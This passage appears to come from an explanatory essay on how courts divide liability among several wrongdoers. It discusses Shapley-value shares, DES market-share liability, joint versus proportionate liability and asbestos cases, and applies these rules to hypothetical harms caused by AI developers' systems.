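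These incentives depend on courts knowing how much care to demand, and from whom. Lando and Schweizer's rule avoids the earlier problem of two companies that would each rather pay half of a $100 loss than spend $90 to prevent it. Only one company needs to spend the money, and if it didn't, a court would find it negligent and charge it the full $100. With a new kind of AI system, a court may not know which company should have spent the money. The model also assumes that the parties act at the same time, and it leaves out insolvency.

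### Blame, foresight and chance

Computer scientists have used the Shapley value to divide blame as well as money. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start with a hundred fishermen who share a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die out. Individually, the fishermen are hardly to blame, since each correctly believed that holding back would not have saved the fish, but as a group they clearly are.

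Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure the blame of groups before that of individuals. They look for the best alternative that a group could have coordinated and work out how much it would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome. They multiply that drop by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of coordinating and N is a number chosen for the situation to set how heavily cost counts. If coordination would have cut the probability by 0.8 at a cost of a quarter of N, the group's blame is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Fishermen with no common language get almost no blame, while fishermen who could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing get a lot. The Shapley formula, applied to group blame instead of harm, then divides the group's blame among its members.

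In another example, a seven-member committee votes down a bill that every member wanted to pass. One member who voted no has a blame score of 0.073, out of a group total of 0.390. A second member has the same beliefs, but changing her vote would have cost her only a quarter as much, so her score is 0.120. By this method, Alder's and Cedar's blame for their race would depend partly on how easily they could have agreed to test for longer.

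Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge an objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility sometimes cannot be divided. Similarly, a stew tastes good because of how its ingredients combine, and no ingredient accounts for a fixed fraction of the flavour. If Cooper is right, the efficiency axiom fails for blame, though courts would still need it to divide damages.

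Shares also depend on whether one looks before or after the event. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, distinguish forward responsibility, which is the power to prevent an event before anyone has acted, from backward responsibility for what then happened. In one of their cases, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun that is already loaded. Before anyone acts, guard 3 and either colleague can together guarantee the prisoner's survival, but no group without guard 3 can, so the forward shares are 2/3 for guard 3 and 1/6 for each of the others.

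Suppose that guard 1 loads, guard 2 holds fire, and guard 3, who has seen what both did, shoots. Guard 3 could have saved the prisoner at that point without anyone's help and bears all the backward responsibility. But if guard 3 shot only because guard 1 had loaded a gun, guards 1 and 3 each bear half of the *causal* responsibility. Cedar is in much the same position as guard 1 in this last version, because its release date hurried Alder.

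*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the method to events that involve chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. When they brake, car 1 fails to stop 20 percent of the time and car 2 fails 60 percent of the time. Neither brakes, and they crash. Had both braked, they would still have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the method assigns responsibility for only the remaining 0.88, giving 0.64 to car 1 and 0.24 to car 2.

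Car 1 gets a larger share because it was better able to stop, so its decision not to brake made a bigger difference. That makes sense as a measure of who could have prevented the crash, but it would be an awkward basis for damages, because the maker of the safer car would pay more for the same bad decision.

### Does causation come in degrees?

Unlike Wright and the Third Restatement, the philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues in *Partial Liability* (2017) that contributions to a loss come in degrees, and that a wrongdoer should be liable only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair what their wrongs did. A wrongdoer who contributed partly to a loss but pays for all of it repairs more than the wrong did. Ordinary speech gives him some support, since people call one thing "mostly" the cause of an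 event, as Hart and Honoré observed in a passage that Ferey and Dehez quote. Under Kaiserman's principle, victims would go uncompensated for whatever part of the loss innocent causes contributed.

The Shapley value does not settle this dispute, because a judge can use it to divide a bill without believing that Dale was two-thirds of a cause. A party's share can also change while its part in events stays the same, which should not happen if the value measured a degree of causation.

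Suppose Birch had run its agents through two separate companies, either of which could have brought down the grid once Dale dropped the review. With four parties, Dale completes the harm in every order except those in which it comes first, so its share would rise from 2/3 to 3/4. The other three would divide the remaining quarter equally. The two Birch companies would still have 1/6 between them, but Alder's share would fall from 1/6 to 1/12 because Birch was organized differently. With nine interchangeable developers, Dale's share would be 90 percent.

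Other splits change the shares differently. If Birch's two companies could cause the blackout only together, Dale's share would fall to 7/12 and Alder's would rise to 1/4. If Dale were two companies, and both had to drop the review for the harm to occur, they would together owe 5/6 instead of 2/3. Courts could treat companies with the same owner as one party, but that rule would not settle whether a developer, the cloud company that hosts its model and the contractor that customized it are one party or three.

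### What a court would have to supply

The formula also requires a figure for the harm that each possible group of parties would have caused. Three parties form seven groups, ten form 1,023, and twenty form more than a million. Only the harm that all the parties caused together actually happened, so the other figures must be estimated. For asbestos, where exposure from many firms builds up over years, Ferey and Dehez suggest using epidemiological models. Napel and Welter quote a practitioner who expects the data for most cartels to be "exceedingly difficult or downright impossible to obtain". But they report that roughly sorting groups by whether they could have raised prices significantly gives shares surprisingly close to the exact ones. Engineers could perhaps simulate Dale's grid without Birch's agents, but estimating how several developers would have behaved if one had stayed out of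 a race would be much harder.

Calculating a share also requires choosing what to compare each party's conduct with. Lando and Schweizer describe two firms that are each legally allowed to emit 10 units of a pollutant. A emits 15 and B emits 25, and the harm in dollars is the square of the total, or $1,600. Compared with lawful emissions of 10 each, the two firms caused $1,200 of extra harm, and A's Shapley value is $300, or a quarter of it. Compared with no emissions, A's Shapley value is $600 of the $1,600, or three-eighths. Negligence law normally uses the first comparison, but courts may use the second when nobody can tell what lawful conduct would have led to.

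Finally, a court would have to account for fault. In the blackout as first described, Dale, Alder and Birch were each necessary, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even though Birch tested carefully. Weighted Shapley values can correct this, and Napel and Welter suggest them for a cartel's ringleader. When every party is necessary, the shares are proportional to the weights. Weights of 5 for Alder, 4 for Dale and 1 for Birch give 50, 40 and 10 percent, and a weight of zero would exempt Birch. But a judge has to choose these weights, and the causal calculation then contributes nothing to the differences between the three companies' shares.

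## What happens when no one can tell whose product did the harm?

A court can apply the NESS test or the Shapley value only if somebody knows what each party did. Nobody knew this in the lawsuits over diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic drug that mimics the hormone oestrogen. British researchers created DES in the late 1930s and never patented it, so any drug company could make it. From 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed companies to sell it for preventing miscarriages. Four million American women took it while pregnant, according to a short history of the leading lawsuit, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*, though a Chicago study had found by 1953 that it did not prevent complications. In 1971, after researchers linked the drug to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, the FDA banned its use in pregnancy.

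Therese Collins was one of the daughters. Justice Callow (1984) recounts in *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co* that her mother took DES while pregnant with her in 1957 and 1958, and that surgeons removed Therese's uterus and part of her vagina when she was seventeen. Her mother remembered only a small white pill. At least 120 companies sold DES in that dose at the time, and perhaps 300 sold the drug at some point in its 24 years on the market. They all used the same formula, pharmacists often handed out whichever brand was in stock, and many of the records had since disappeared. Therese could not show that any one company was more likely than not to have supplied the pills, just as no one supplier could be identified for the splinter of glass in the hospital loaf.

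### Hunters, racers and blasting caps

The daughters first relied on three older doctrines. *Alternative liability* comes from *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, a pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell who had fired it. The court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. If neither could, each was liable for the whole injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Justice Mosk (1980) explained why this doctrine did not help Judith Sindell, another of the daughters. Both hunters were in court, but her appeal involved only five of roughly 200 manufacturers, and it might have been that none of the five had made the drug that harmed her.

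*Concert of action* makes everyone in an illegal street race liable when one driver crashes, because the drivers had at least a tacit agreement to do something wrong. The drug companies had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. Mosk thought this was normal business in most industries and did not show an agreement to test too little.

*Enterprise liability* comes from a 1972 case about thirteen children injured by blasting caps in twelve separate accidents. Six companies made almost all the caps in the United States and had left some of the safety work to their trade association, so the judge reasoned that they jointly controlled the danger. This reasoning was much less plausible for about 200 drug companies that had no such arrangement and followed standards largely set by the FDA.

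### A fifth of every claim

The California court therefore made a new rule, by four votes to three. A daughter had to sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each maker owed a part of her damages equal to its share of sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the DES her mother took. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it did not start making DES until after she was born.

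Mosk defended this rule, known as *market-share liability*, with an argument about averages. Suppose 1,000 daughters each lose $100,000, and one company made 20 percent of the pills. With perfect records, the company would owe about $20 million to the roughly 200 daughters it harmed. Under the new rule it pays $20,000 to each of the 1,000, which is also $20 million. The company pays many people it never harmed, but its total bill is about right. With so many claims, the true number of daughters it harmed would probably lie between 175 and 225, so the bill would probably be within about an eighth of the correct amount.

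Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay even though it had, much more likely than not, played no part in the plaintiff's injury. He also thought the rule favoured these plaintiffs over ordinary ones, because someone who knows who injured her gets nothing if that person is bankrupt, while a DES daughter could choose among solvent companies.

The strength of the second objection depended on whether the companies in court had to cover the shares of absent companies, which the court had left open. *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories*, a 1984 Washington case, illustrates the problem with a $100,000 claim against companies that together made 60 percent of the DES. A company with 20 percent of the market would pay $20,000 if it covered only its own share, or $33,333 if the companies in court had to pay the full $100,000. California chose the smaller figure in *Brown v.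 Superior Court* in 1988, so the daughter in this example would get $60,000. She would bear the loss from the missing companies, much as the victim of a bankrupt wrongdoer does. This removes most of Richardson's second objection but leaves his first.

### Wisconsin, Washington and New York

Other states accepted Mosk's aim but changed the rule. The Wisconsin court doubted that anyone could reconstruct market shares from such poor records. Under its rule, *risk contribution*, a jury divides the damages according to the companies' conduct as a whole. Callow writes that the jury may consider, among other things, a company's market share and whether it tested DES, warned of its dangers, led or followed others in selling it, or kept selling it after it should have known of the hazard. A daughter can sue a single company and recover all her damages from it, though that company may bring others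 into the case.

In Washington, the companies that cannot clear themselves start with equal shares, and each can reduce its share by proving that its market share was smaller. With four companies, each starts at 25 percent. If one proves that it had 10 percent of the market, the other three go up to 30 percent each. This rule encourages companies to find their records, but it can be harsh on a small company that has lost them.

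New York had nearly 500 DES cases pending when Chief Judge Wachtler (1989), in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co*, chose a simpler rule based on national sales. California had spent years trying to measure smaller markets before settling on national figures. Wachtler admitted that a company's payments in New York would no longer match the harm it had done there. He based liability instead on the risk each company had created for the public. He therefore thought that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy should pay even if it could prove that it had not made the plaintiff's pill, since a company should not escape liability merely because its pills had a memorable shape.

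| State | What determines a company's share | Can it escape by proving it did not make the pill? | Does the victim recover everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Its share of sales | Yes | Only if every maker is in court |
| Wisconsin | The jury's view of its conduct and the risk it created | Yes | Yes, if the companies in court can pay |
| Washington | An equal share, until it proves its actual sales | Yes | Not if every company in court proves its share |
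| New York | Its share of national sales | No | Only if every maker is in court |

Wachtler's argument about memorable pills is weaker than it looks, because New York kept the ordinary rule for cases in which the daughter could identify the maker. If everyone remembers the pills of the company with 20 percent of the market, that company pays the 200 daughters it harmed in full, which costs $20 million. In New York it also pays $20,000 to each of the other 800, although they all know it did not make their mothers' pills. That adds $16 million, so the company pays $36 million in total for $20 million of harm. Judge Mollen, who dissented on this point, noted that no other state with a collective rule had refused to let companies clear themselves.

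### Where courts stopped

Many courts rejected market-share liability. Geistfeld, in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* (2006), cites a count in which no more than twenty American jurisdictions had decided the question and nine had refused. Iowa's supreme court compared the rule to an insurance scheme and thought only a legislature should create one. The Missouri court feared the rule would discourage drug research while doing little for safety, since companies would face liability however careful they were.

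Outside the DES cases, courts usually refused to apply market-share liability because the products were not "fungible", or interchangeable. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected it for asbestos in 1987 because different products contained different amounts of asbestos and the largest supplier could not be sued. Sales were therefore a poor measure of risk. Handguns also differ in design, and some makers are more careful than others about who sells them. Appeal courts overturned decisions that had treated guns as fungible.

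Courts also worried about the supply of vaccines. The price of one childhood vaccine rose from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, $8 of which was a reserve for insurance. In 1989, New Jersey's highest court refused to apply the rule to such a vaccine, partly because Congress had already set up a compensation scheme.

A few courts did extend market share liability beyond DES. Rostron, in *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004), found reported cases on only five other products: mineral spirits, blood-clotting proteins, asbestos brake pads, one vaccine, and MTBE, a petrol additive that polluted groundwater. Like DES, MTBE is the same chemical whoever makes it, and nothing about the polluted water shows which company the MTBE came from.

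Wisconsin went further with lead paint. Steven Thomas, born in 1990, suffered lasting brain damage from old paint in rented houses in Milwaukee. The houses dated from 1900 and 1905, so the paint could have been applied at almost any time over many decades, and the pigment came in several chemical forms. In *Thomas Ex Rel. Gramling v. Mallett*, Justice Butler (2005) still allowed Thomas to use risk contribution against the pigment makers. A toxicologist had testified that the differences in formula did not affect how much lead a child's body absorbs. A dissent objected that Wisconsin was now the only state with collective liability in such cases, and that some companies might pay for injuries they could not have caused.

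The extension has had limited results. The state legislature restricted it in 2011, and the standard jury instruction published by the Wisconsin State Law Library covers only suits that began before 1 February of that year. About 170 lead-paint suits relied on the theory, according to Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory* (2021). The first three to reach trial led to a $6 million judgment in 2019, but a federal appeals court reversed it in 2021.

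### Would it work for AI?

The DES rules would be irrelevant to Dale Power's blackout, because everyone knows whose agents were on the grid and both developers' agents were needed to cause it. The rules might matter if a group built a weapon with one developer's model and investigators could not tell whose model it was.

AI models are much less alike than DES pills. Rostron distinguishes three meanings of "fungible": products may do the same job, look the same, or carry the same risk. Only equal risk is essential to dividing damages in proportion to sales. Two AI models may do the same job for most customers while one has far weaker safeguards against helping someone make a weapon. If the careful developer has 60 percent of the market and the careless one 20 percent, the careful developer would pay three times as much as the careless one under this rule. Some models have no sales figures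 because people download them for free or the developer uses them only internally.

A careful developer might not have to pay anything. Mosk distinguished the DES cases from a lawsuit by a man injured by a broken fencing sabre. He lost because the sabre could have come from either of two makers and he had not shown that both had sold defective sabres. If Alder was careless and Birch was not, and the harmful instructions could have come from either, the victims might lose for the same reason.

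AI systems can also leave better evidence than pills. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep logs of what people asked and what the model answered. A rule that lets companies clear themselves gives the developer a reason to keep these logs, because it could use them to show that its model was not involved. New York's rule removes much of that reason. Downloaded models remain hard to trace, though, because the developer has no logs of their use.

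The most serious difficulty is that the averaging argument works only when there are many injuries. It could work for thousands of frauds committed with untraceable AI tools, provided the tools were similar. But if there is only one catastrophe, with a loss of $100 million, and a developer with 20 percent of sales pays $20 million, no later cases will offset the error in that payment. There is an 80 percent chance that the developer did no harm and has paid $20 million too much, and a 20 percent chance that it did all the harm and has paid $80 million too little.

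### Paying for the risk

Wachtler's idea that companies should pay for the risk they created can also apply to a single catastrophe. Suppose three developers have equal sales, and their models have yearly chances of 3, 1 and 1 in 10,000 of causing a $100 billion catastrophe that nobody could trace to a particular model. The first developer created three-fifths of the risk, so it would owe $60 billion if the catastrophe happened. The total chance of a catastrophe is 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first developer's expected bill is $30 million a year. That equals the expected harm from its own model, which is 3 in 10,000 of $100 billion. The developer's liability therefore matches the harm it causes when averaged over possible outcomes, rather than over many victims.

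This also answers Missouri's complaint about safety. If the first developer halves its own risk, its expected bill and the expected harm both fall by $15 million a year. If the three divided the loss by sales, its expected bill would fall by only $5 million, and the other two developers would get the rest of the benefit. The calculation assumes that the developer could pay $60 billion and that somebody can measure each model's risk, which is much harder than counting the pills each company sold.

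Rostron suggests ways to adjust shares for risk when products differ. Courts could use safety-test results for vaccines, expert assessments for brake pads, and, for guns, each maker's share of the injuries that investigators can trace. Something similar might be possible for AI if developers' models had already caused many smaller, traceable incidents, though a model's record in small frauds may be a poor guide to its danger in a biological attack. Rostron accepts that no method of dividing damages helps a victim who cannot show that this kind of product caused the injury. The DES daughters could show that DES had caused theirs, but the victims of a biological attack might be unable to prove that any AI model had made a difference if the attackers could have found the same instructions in a library.

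Lawyers disagree about whether liability for risk would still be tort law. Many scholars read the DES cases as compensating people for exposure to a risk, but only if they go on to suffer the injury. Geistfeld replies that judges evidently don't see it that way. Almost any daughter could prove that a company had exposed her to some risk, so if that were enough, the rule would not have been so controversial. He proposes that the victim first prove, in the ordinary way, that a group of wrongdoers caused the injury. Each member then pays according to the risk it created, which need not match its sales, and careful developers would not be liable. This is the more promising version for AI because victims would still have to meet the usual requirement of causation, by showing that the harm came from someone in the group.

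If only two or three careless developers could have been the source, the victims may not need a DES rule. All the suspects would be in court, as both hunters were in *Summers v. Tice*. Under that case, any developer that could not prove it wasn't the source would be liable for the whole catastrophe.

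## Should each wrongdoer owe the whole loss or only a share?

Each hunter in *Summers v. Tice* owed the full cost of the eye injury, while each drug company in *Brown v. Superior Court* owed only a share proportional to its sales. Courts and legislatures face the same choice whenever several parties are liable for one loss, and the choice matters most when one of them is bankrupt.

Suppose three waste companies, Hale, Ives and Judd, together poison a reservoir and cause a $100 million loss. A court assigns them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the responsibility, but Hale is nearly bankrupt and can pay only $10 million. Under *several liability*, also called proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share. Ives pays $30 million and Judd $20 million, so with Hale's $10 million the victims receive $60 million.

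Under *joint and several liability*, the victims can demand the whole loss from any of the three. Suppose they collect all $100 million from Judd. Judd can then bring a *contribution claim*, which lets a party that paid more than its share recover the excess from the others who were liable. Judd gets $10 million from Hale. If the court divides the remaining $90 million between Ives and Judd in proportion to their shares, 3 to 2, Ives bears $54 million and Judd $36 million. If Ives owes only its original $30 million, Judd bears $60 million, three times its share.

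| Rule (amounts in $ million) | Hale | Ives | Judd | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Joint and several, with Hale's unpaid part divided | 10 | 54 | 36 | 100 |
| Joint and several, with Hale's unpaid part left to Judd | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |

If Hale could pay in full, the companies would end up paying 50, 30 and 20 under every rule. Joint liability would still save the victims from having to find and sue all three, but the main dispute is about Hale's missing $40 million.

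### Who should cover the missing money?

The simplest argument for joint liability is that Ives and Judd did something wrong and the victims did not. English judges add an argument about causation. In the House of Lords' *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), Lord Hoffmann quotes an older judgment about four men who strike someone one after another. The shock costs him a month's wages, and each man owes the full amount because each helped cause a single loss. If they had caused four separate injuries, each would pay only for his own. Hoffmann explains that a person who caused a harm is not entitled to pay less because somebody else caused it too.

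How convincing this is depends on how the contributions combined. If the poisoning was a threshold harm that needed all three companies, Judd could have prevented the whole loss, and $36 million doesn't look excessive. If the harm was additive, Judd caused only $20 million of it, and it is much less clear why Judd should pay for Hale's part. Courts usually treat additive harm as divisible and make each party pay only for what it added.

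Joint liability is hardest on a minor contributor. If Ives also went bankrupt and paid nothing, Judd would owe $90 million despite bearing only 20 percent of the responsibility. Victims' lawyers therefore have a reason to look for a "deep pocket", a rich defendant who played a small part. The California court in *Brown* refused to make the DES companies jointly liable partly because a company's bill would then have depended on what it could afford. Hoffmann also points to American asbestos suits, where joint liability increasingly falls on still-solvent companies that had very little to do with the victim's exposure. In an AI case, the deep pocket might be a cloud company much richer than the developer, if a jury found it even slightly at fault.

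Some places combine the two rules. In California, where some of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, each party at fault can owe the whole of the victim's medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

Neither rule makes Hale more careful. Hale is *judgment-proof*, meaning it can't pay all the damages it owes, so the unpaid part does not deter it. It stands to lose at most $10 million under either rule. But if the law charges only careless companies, joint liability raises the amount Judd can save by being careful from $20 million to $36 million. Joint liability also gives Ives and Judd a reason to check a business partner's finances and safety before working with it, though that is little help if the companies are strangers.

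### When proportional shares give the right incentives

Two economists at Leiden University, Van Velthoven and Van Wijck (2009), in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*, worked out when a rule of shares makes everyone take the right amount of care. Under their rule, each careless party pays for the risk it added, given what the others did, as a fraction of the total risk. For two parties A and B, A pays:

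loss × (a + x) ÷ (n + a + b + x)

Here n is the risk from nature or chance, a and b are the risks that A and B would each add alone, and x is the extra risk from the combination. If the two risks overlap, x is negative. If x is zero, the risks are *additive*.

The rule always works when risks are additive. In the earlier earthquake example, nature and the three companies each contribute 1 percentage point to a yearly risk of 4 percent. If an earthquake would cause $100 million of harm, each company would owe $25 million after one. Its expected payment is 4 percent of that, or $1 million a year, which equals the expected harm it adds. Each company therefore has a reason to take any precaution that removes its part of the risk for less than $1 million a year, whatever the other two do. The victims bear the quarter of the loss attributed to nature. If the court instead divided the whole loss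 among the companies, each would expect to pay $1.33 million a year for adding $1 million of expected harm.

When the risks are not additive, the shares no longer add up to the whole. Van Velthoven and Van Wijck discuss *Rouse v Squires*, a 1973 English case in which a careless driver's lorry skidded and blocked two lanes of a motorway. Minutes later a second driver, going too fast, failed to stop and killed a man who was helping at the scene. The Court of Appeal attributed 25 percent of the blame to the first driver and 75 percent to the second. But the death would not have happened unless both drivers were careless, so each driver's carelessness added all of the risk. Under the Leiden rule each owes 100 percent of the loss, and the state collects the surplus as a kind of fine. In the blackout, Alder, Birch and Dale would each owe the whole loss, and the state would keep two-thirds of what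 they paid.

This can be hard on a victim who was also careless. Mr Badger smoked, worked with asbestos for the British Ministry of Defence, and died of lung cancer at 63. His risk of the disease by then was about 15 percent. It would have been 3 percent without the asbestos, and 6.5 percent with the asbestos if he had given up smoking at 40. The Ministry therefore added 12 of the 15 percentage points and should pay 80 percent of the loss. But Badger's smoking added 8.5 points, and 1.3 points would have remained in any case, so his widow should bear 65 percent of the loss. On this calculation she receives 35 percent and the state keeps the other 45. The court gave her 80 percent. The Leiden result may create the right incentives, but it seems unfair to the widow.

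Overlapping risks have the opposite effect. As under the but-for test, neither of two fire-setters pays if each fire alone would have destroyed the house, so a public fund has to compensate the owner. The rule can also lead everyone to be careless because everyone else is, which is the outcome Lando and Schweizer wanted to avoid.

Van Velthoven and Van Wijck find joint liability better when the parties act in concert. Partners who plan together consider their combined liability, so charging each of them the whole loss would make them give up activities that are worth the risk. Together, they should owe the full loss only once. Proportional shares can also fail when parties act in sequence, if the earlier party owes only for the harm it would have caused had everyone after it been careful. A developer that could assume its customers would be careful would have too little reason to build safeguards.

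The article also summarises an older result by Kornhauser and Revesz on fault liability. They found that if courts demand the right amount of care, joint liability gives efficient incentives and fixed shares do not, for much the same reason that neither of two companies would spend $90 to avoid a $50 bill. All these calculations assume that the parties can pay what they owe.

### Asbestos and the British Parliament

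*Barker v Corus* concerned mesothelioma, an incurable cancer caused by asbestos. Breathing more asbestos makes the disease more likely, but a single exposure may be enough, and doctors can't tell which exposure caused it. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made an exception to the ordinary rules of proof. It allowed a worker whom several employers had carelessly exposed to sue any of them, because each had increased his risk.

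The court had not decided whether such an employer owed everything or only a part. Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks at one company, for about six months at another that later became Corus, and for several short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The first company was insolvent and had no known insurer. The lower courts held Corus liable for the whole loss, less 20 percent for Barker's own carelessness. The court heard a more extreme case at the same time, in which two bankrupt shipyards accounted for 83 percent of the time Mr Patterson had worked with asbestos and two solvent employers for roughly 8 percent each. Under the lower courts' rule, either solvent employer could owe the whole loss.

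CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims* reports that the Lords rejected that rule by four votes to one. Hoffmann reasoned that nobody had shown that Corus caused the cancer. Corus was liable for creating a risk, which can be divided even though the cancer can't, just as someone who buys more raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning. Each employer should therefore pay in proportion to the risk it created. He accepted that a party that had caused the harm should pay for all of it, but thought it unfair to demand this of one that only might have caused it. Under this approach, Patterson's family would have received about 17 percent of their loss.

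Parliament reversed the result in less than three months. Under the *Compensation Act 2006*, an employer that is liable for a worker's mesothelioma owes all the damages, jointly and severally with any other liable employers, and can claim contributions from them. But the Act covers only mesothelioma. The At Work Partnership reports that in 2016 the Court of Appeal applied Hoffmann's proportional rule to a man with asbestos-related lung cancer, who recovered only part of his damages. So if two men worked for the same careless employers and some of those employers went bankrupt, the man with mesothelioma would recover everything from any employer that was still solvent, while the man with lung cancer would lose the bankrupt employers' shares. No principle explains this difference, which exists because Parliament decided who should bear the bankruptcies for only one disease.

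Hoffmann's distinction is still useful for AI. If investigators establish that Alder's agents and Birch's agents both helped cause the blackout, it is fair for each company to owe the whole loss. But if an attacker used a model from one of five careless developers and nobody can tell which one, four of the five did no harm, so Hoffmann's argument for shares is much stronger.

### How a judge arrived at 9 percent

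The US Supreme Court made the opposite choice from Parliament in *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009; full text on FindLaw). Brown & Bryant, a distributor of farm chemicals in Arvin, California, let chemicals leak into the soil and groundwater for almost thirty years. From 1975 it also used a neighbouring plot owned by two railway companies. It was insolvent by 1989, and over the next decade the federal and state governments spent more than $8 million on the clean-up. The governments sued the railways, which were strictly liable as landowners under the federal law on hazardous waste sites, and Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals.

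Under that law, a defendant owes the whole cost unless it can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. The governments and the railways had each argued for all or nothing, so the trial judge worked out a division without their help. The railways owned 19 percent of the land. Brown & Bryant had used the railways' plot for 45 percent of its time in business. Only two of the three main chemicals had leaked there in amounts that needed cleaning up, and the judge found that those two accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. Multiplying 0.19 by 0.45 by 0.66 gives 5.6 percent, which the judge rounded up to 6 and then increased by half to allow for errors, making the railways' share 9 percent.

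An appeals court found the evidence too weak to divide the liability and held the railways and Shell responsible for the whole cost. The Supreme Court restored the railways' 9 percent share and cleared Shell, which had sold a useful product without intending anyone to spill it. Because Brown & Bryant was insolvent, taxpayers paid most of the bill.

The Court's arithmetic on this point is correct. The Court admitted that the evidence for the two-thirds figure was weak, but called any mistake harmless because the judge then increased the result by half, which cancels the reduction to two-thirds. Area and time alone give 8.55 percent, which rounds to 9. The opinion at one point inverts the time fraction, describing it as the length of the business divided by the length of the lease. That would be about 2.2, but the judge correctly used 0.45.

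Mugdan (2010), a US Environmental Protection Agency official writing in a personal capacity, points out a worse fault in *The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic*: the method's shares do not add up to 100 percent. Brown & Bryant owned the other 81 percent of the land for the whole period and handled all the chemicals, so its share is 81 percent. Adding the railways' 6 percent brings the total to only 87. Mugdan also imagines two companies that run a site for ten years each and spill equal amounts of equally toxic chemicals. Each accounts for half the time and half the chemicals, so each gets 25 percent, and half the pollution is assigned to nobody. He suggests scaling all the shares up until they total 100 percent, which would give the railways 6.9 percent.

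The judge's method understates the railways' share of the site's use, measured in acres multiplied by years. Brown & Bryant used the railways' 0.9 acres for 13 years, or 11.7 acre-years, and its own 3.8 acres for about 29 years, or about 110 acre-years. The railways' part of the total is just under 10 percent. The judge's method gives 8.55 percent because it divides by all the land for all the years, including the years before 1975, when the railways' plot was not yet part of the site.

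The error was small in Arvin but could be much larger with AI, because a court with little evidence might multiply a developer's share of users by its share of computing power. Three identical developers would each have a third of the users and a third of the computing power, so each would owe a ninth of the loss, and two-thirds of it would go unpaid.

### European rules

The European Union has chosen joint liability for defective products. Under Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, software, including AI systems, counts as a product. If two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them. A business can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that an outsider's conduct contributed. National law governs the contribution claims that follow between the businesses, but a manufacturer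 that builds a small software firm's component into its product can agree in advance not to seek a contribution from that firm.

If the blackout happened in Europe and both developers' agents were defective, a bereaved family could claim its whole loss from Birch. Careful testing would not in itself be a defence, but where national law allows, Birch could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Dale only used the agents, so the family would have to sue it under national law and would normally have to prove fault.

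The proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have helped victims prove their case in that second lawsuit. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault caused what its system did. But the proposal left the division of a loss among several wrongdoers to national law, so its withdrawal did not change how defendants share the loss.

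### American negligence law

According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. It is unsettled whether an AI model is a "product", and so subject to stricter rules, although one federal trial court decided in 2025 that a chatbot was one.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence should remain the main rule, partly because a developer may be unable to pay for the damage it causes. He imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, but the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would take everything the developer has, so it chooses the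 more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer one, because a jury may then find that it took reasonable care and owes nothing.

Joint liability strengthens Ramakrishnan's argument. If only careless developers are liable, a careful one avoids paying its rivals' unpaid shares as well as its own. Under strict joint liability, a careful developer whose model contributed to the catastrophe would still have to cover whatever a bankrupt rival could not pay. But the argument relies on juries to recognise reasonable care in a new technology, and the victims get nothing from a developer that the jury clears.

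Victims must also prove causation. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability, objects that it may be impossible to show that the safety tests a developer skipped would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the proof of causation when carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages rather than a fraction for the lost chance of rescue. A court that reasoned the same way might make a careless developer pay for an entire cyberattack that its model had only probably made possible. Ramakrishnan still thinks lawsuits are inadequate without regulation, because the fear of being sued discourages developers from investigating their models' dangers.

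Legislatures have so far changed only parts of this law. Ramakrishnan lists a California statute that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and laws in California and New York that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under product liability principles. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill, excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm, and English courts have struggled with almost the same phrase for decades.

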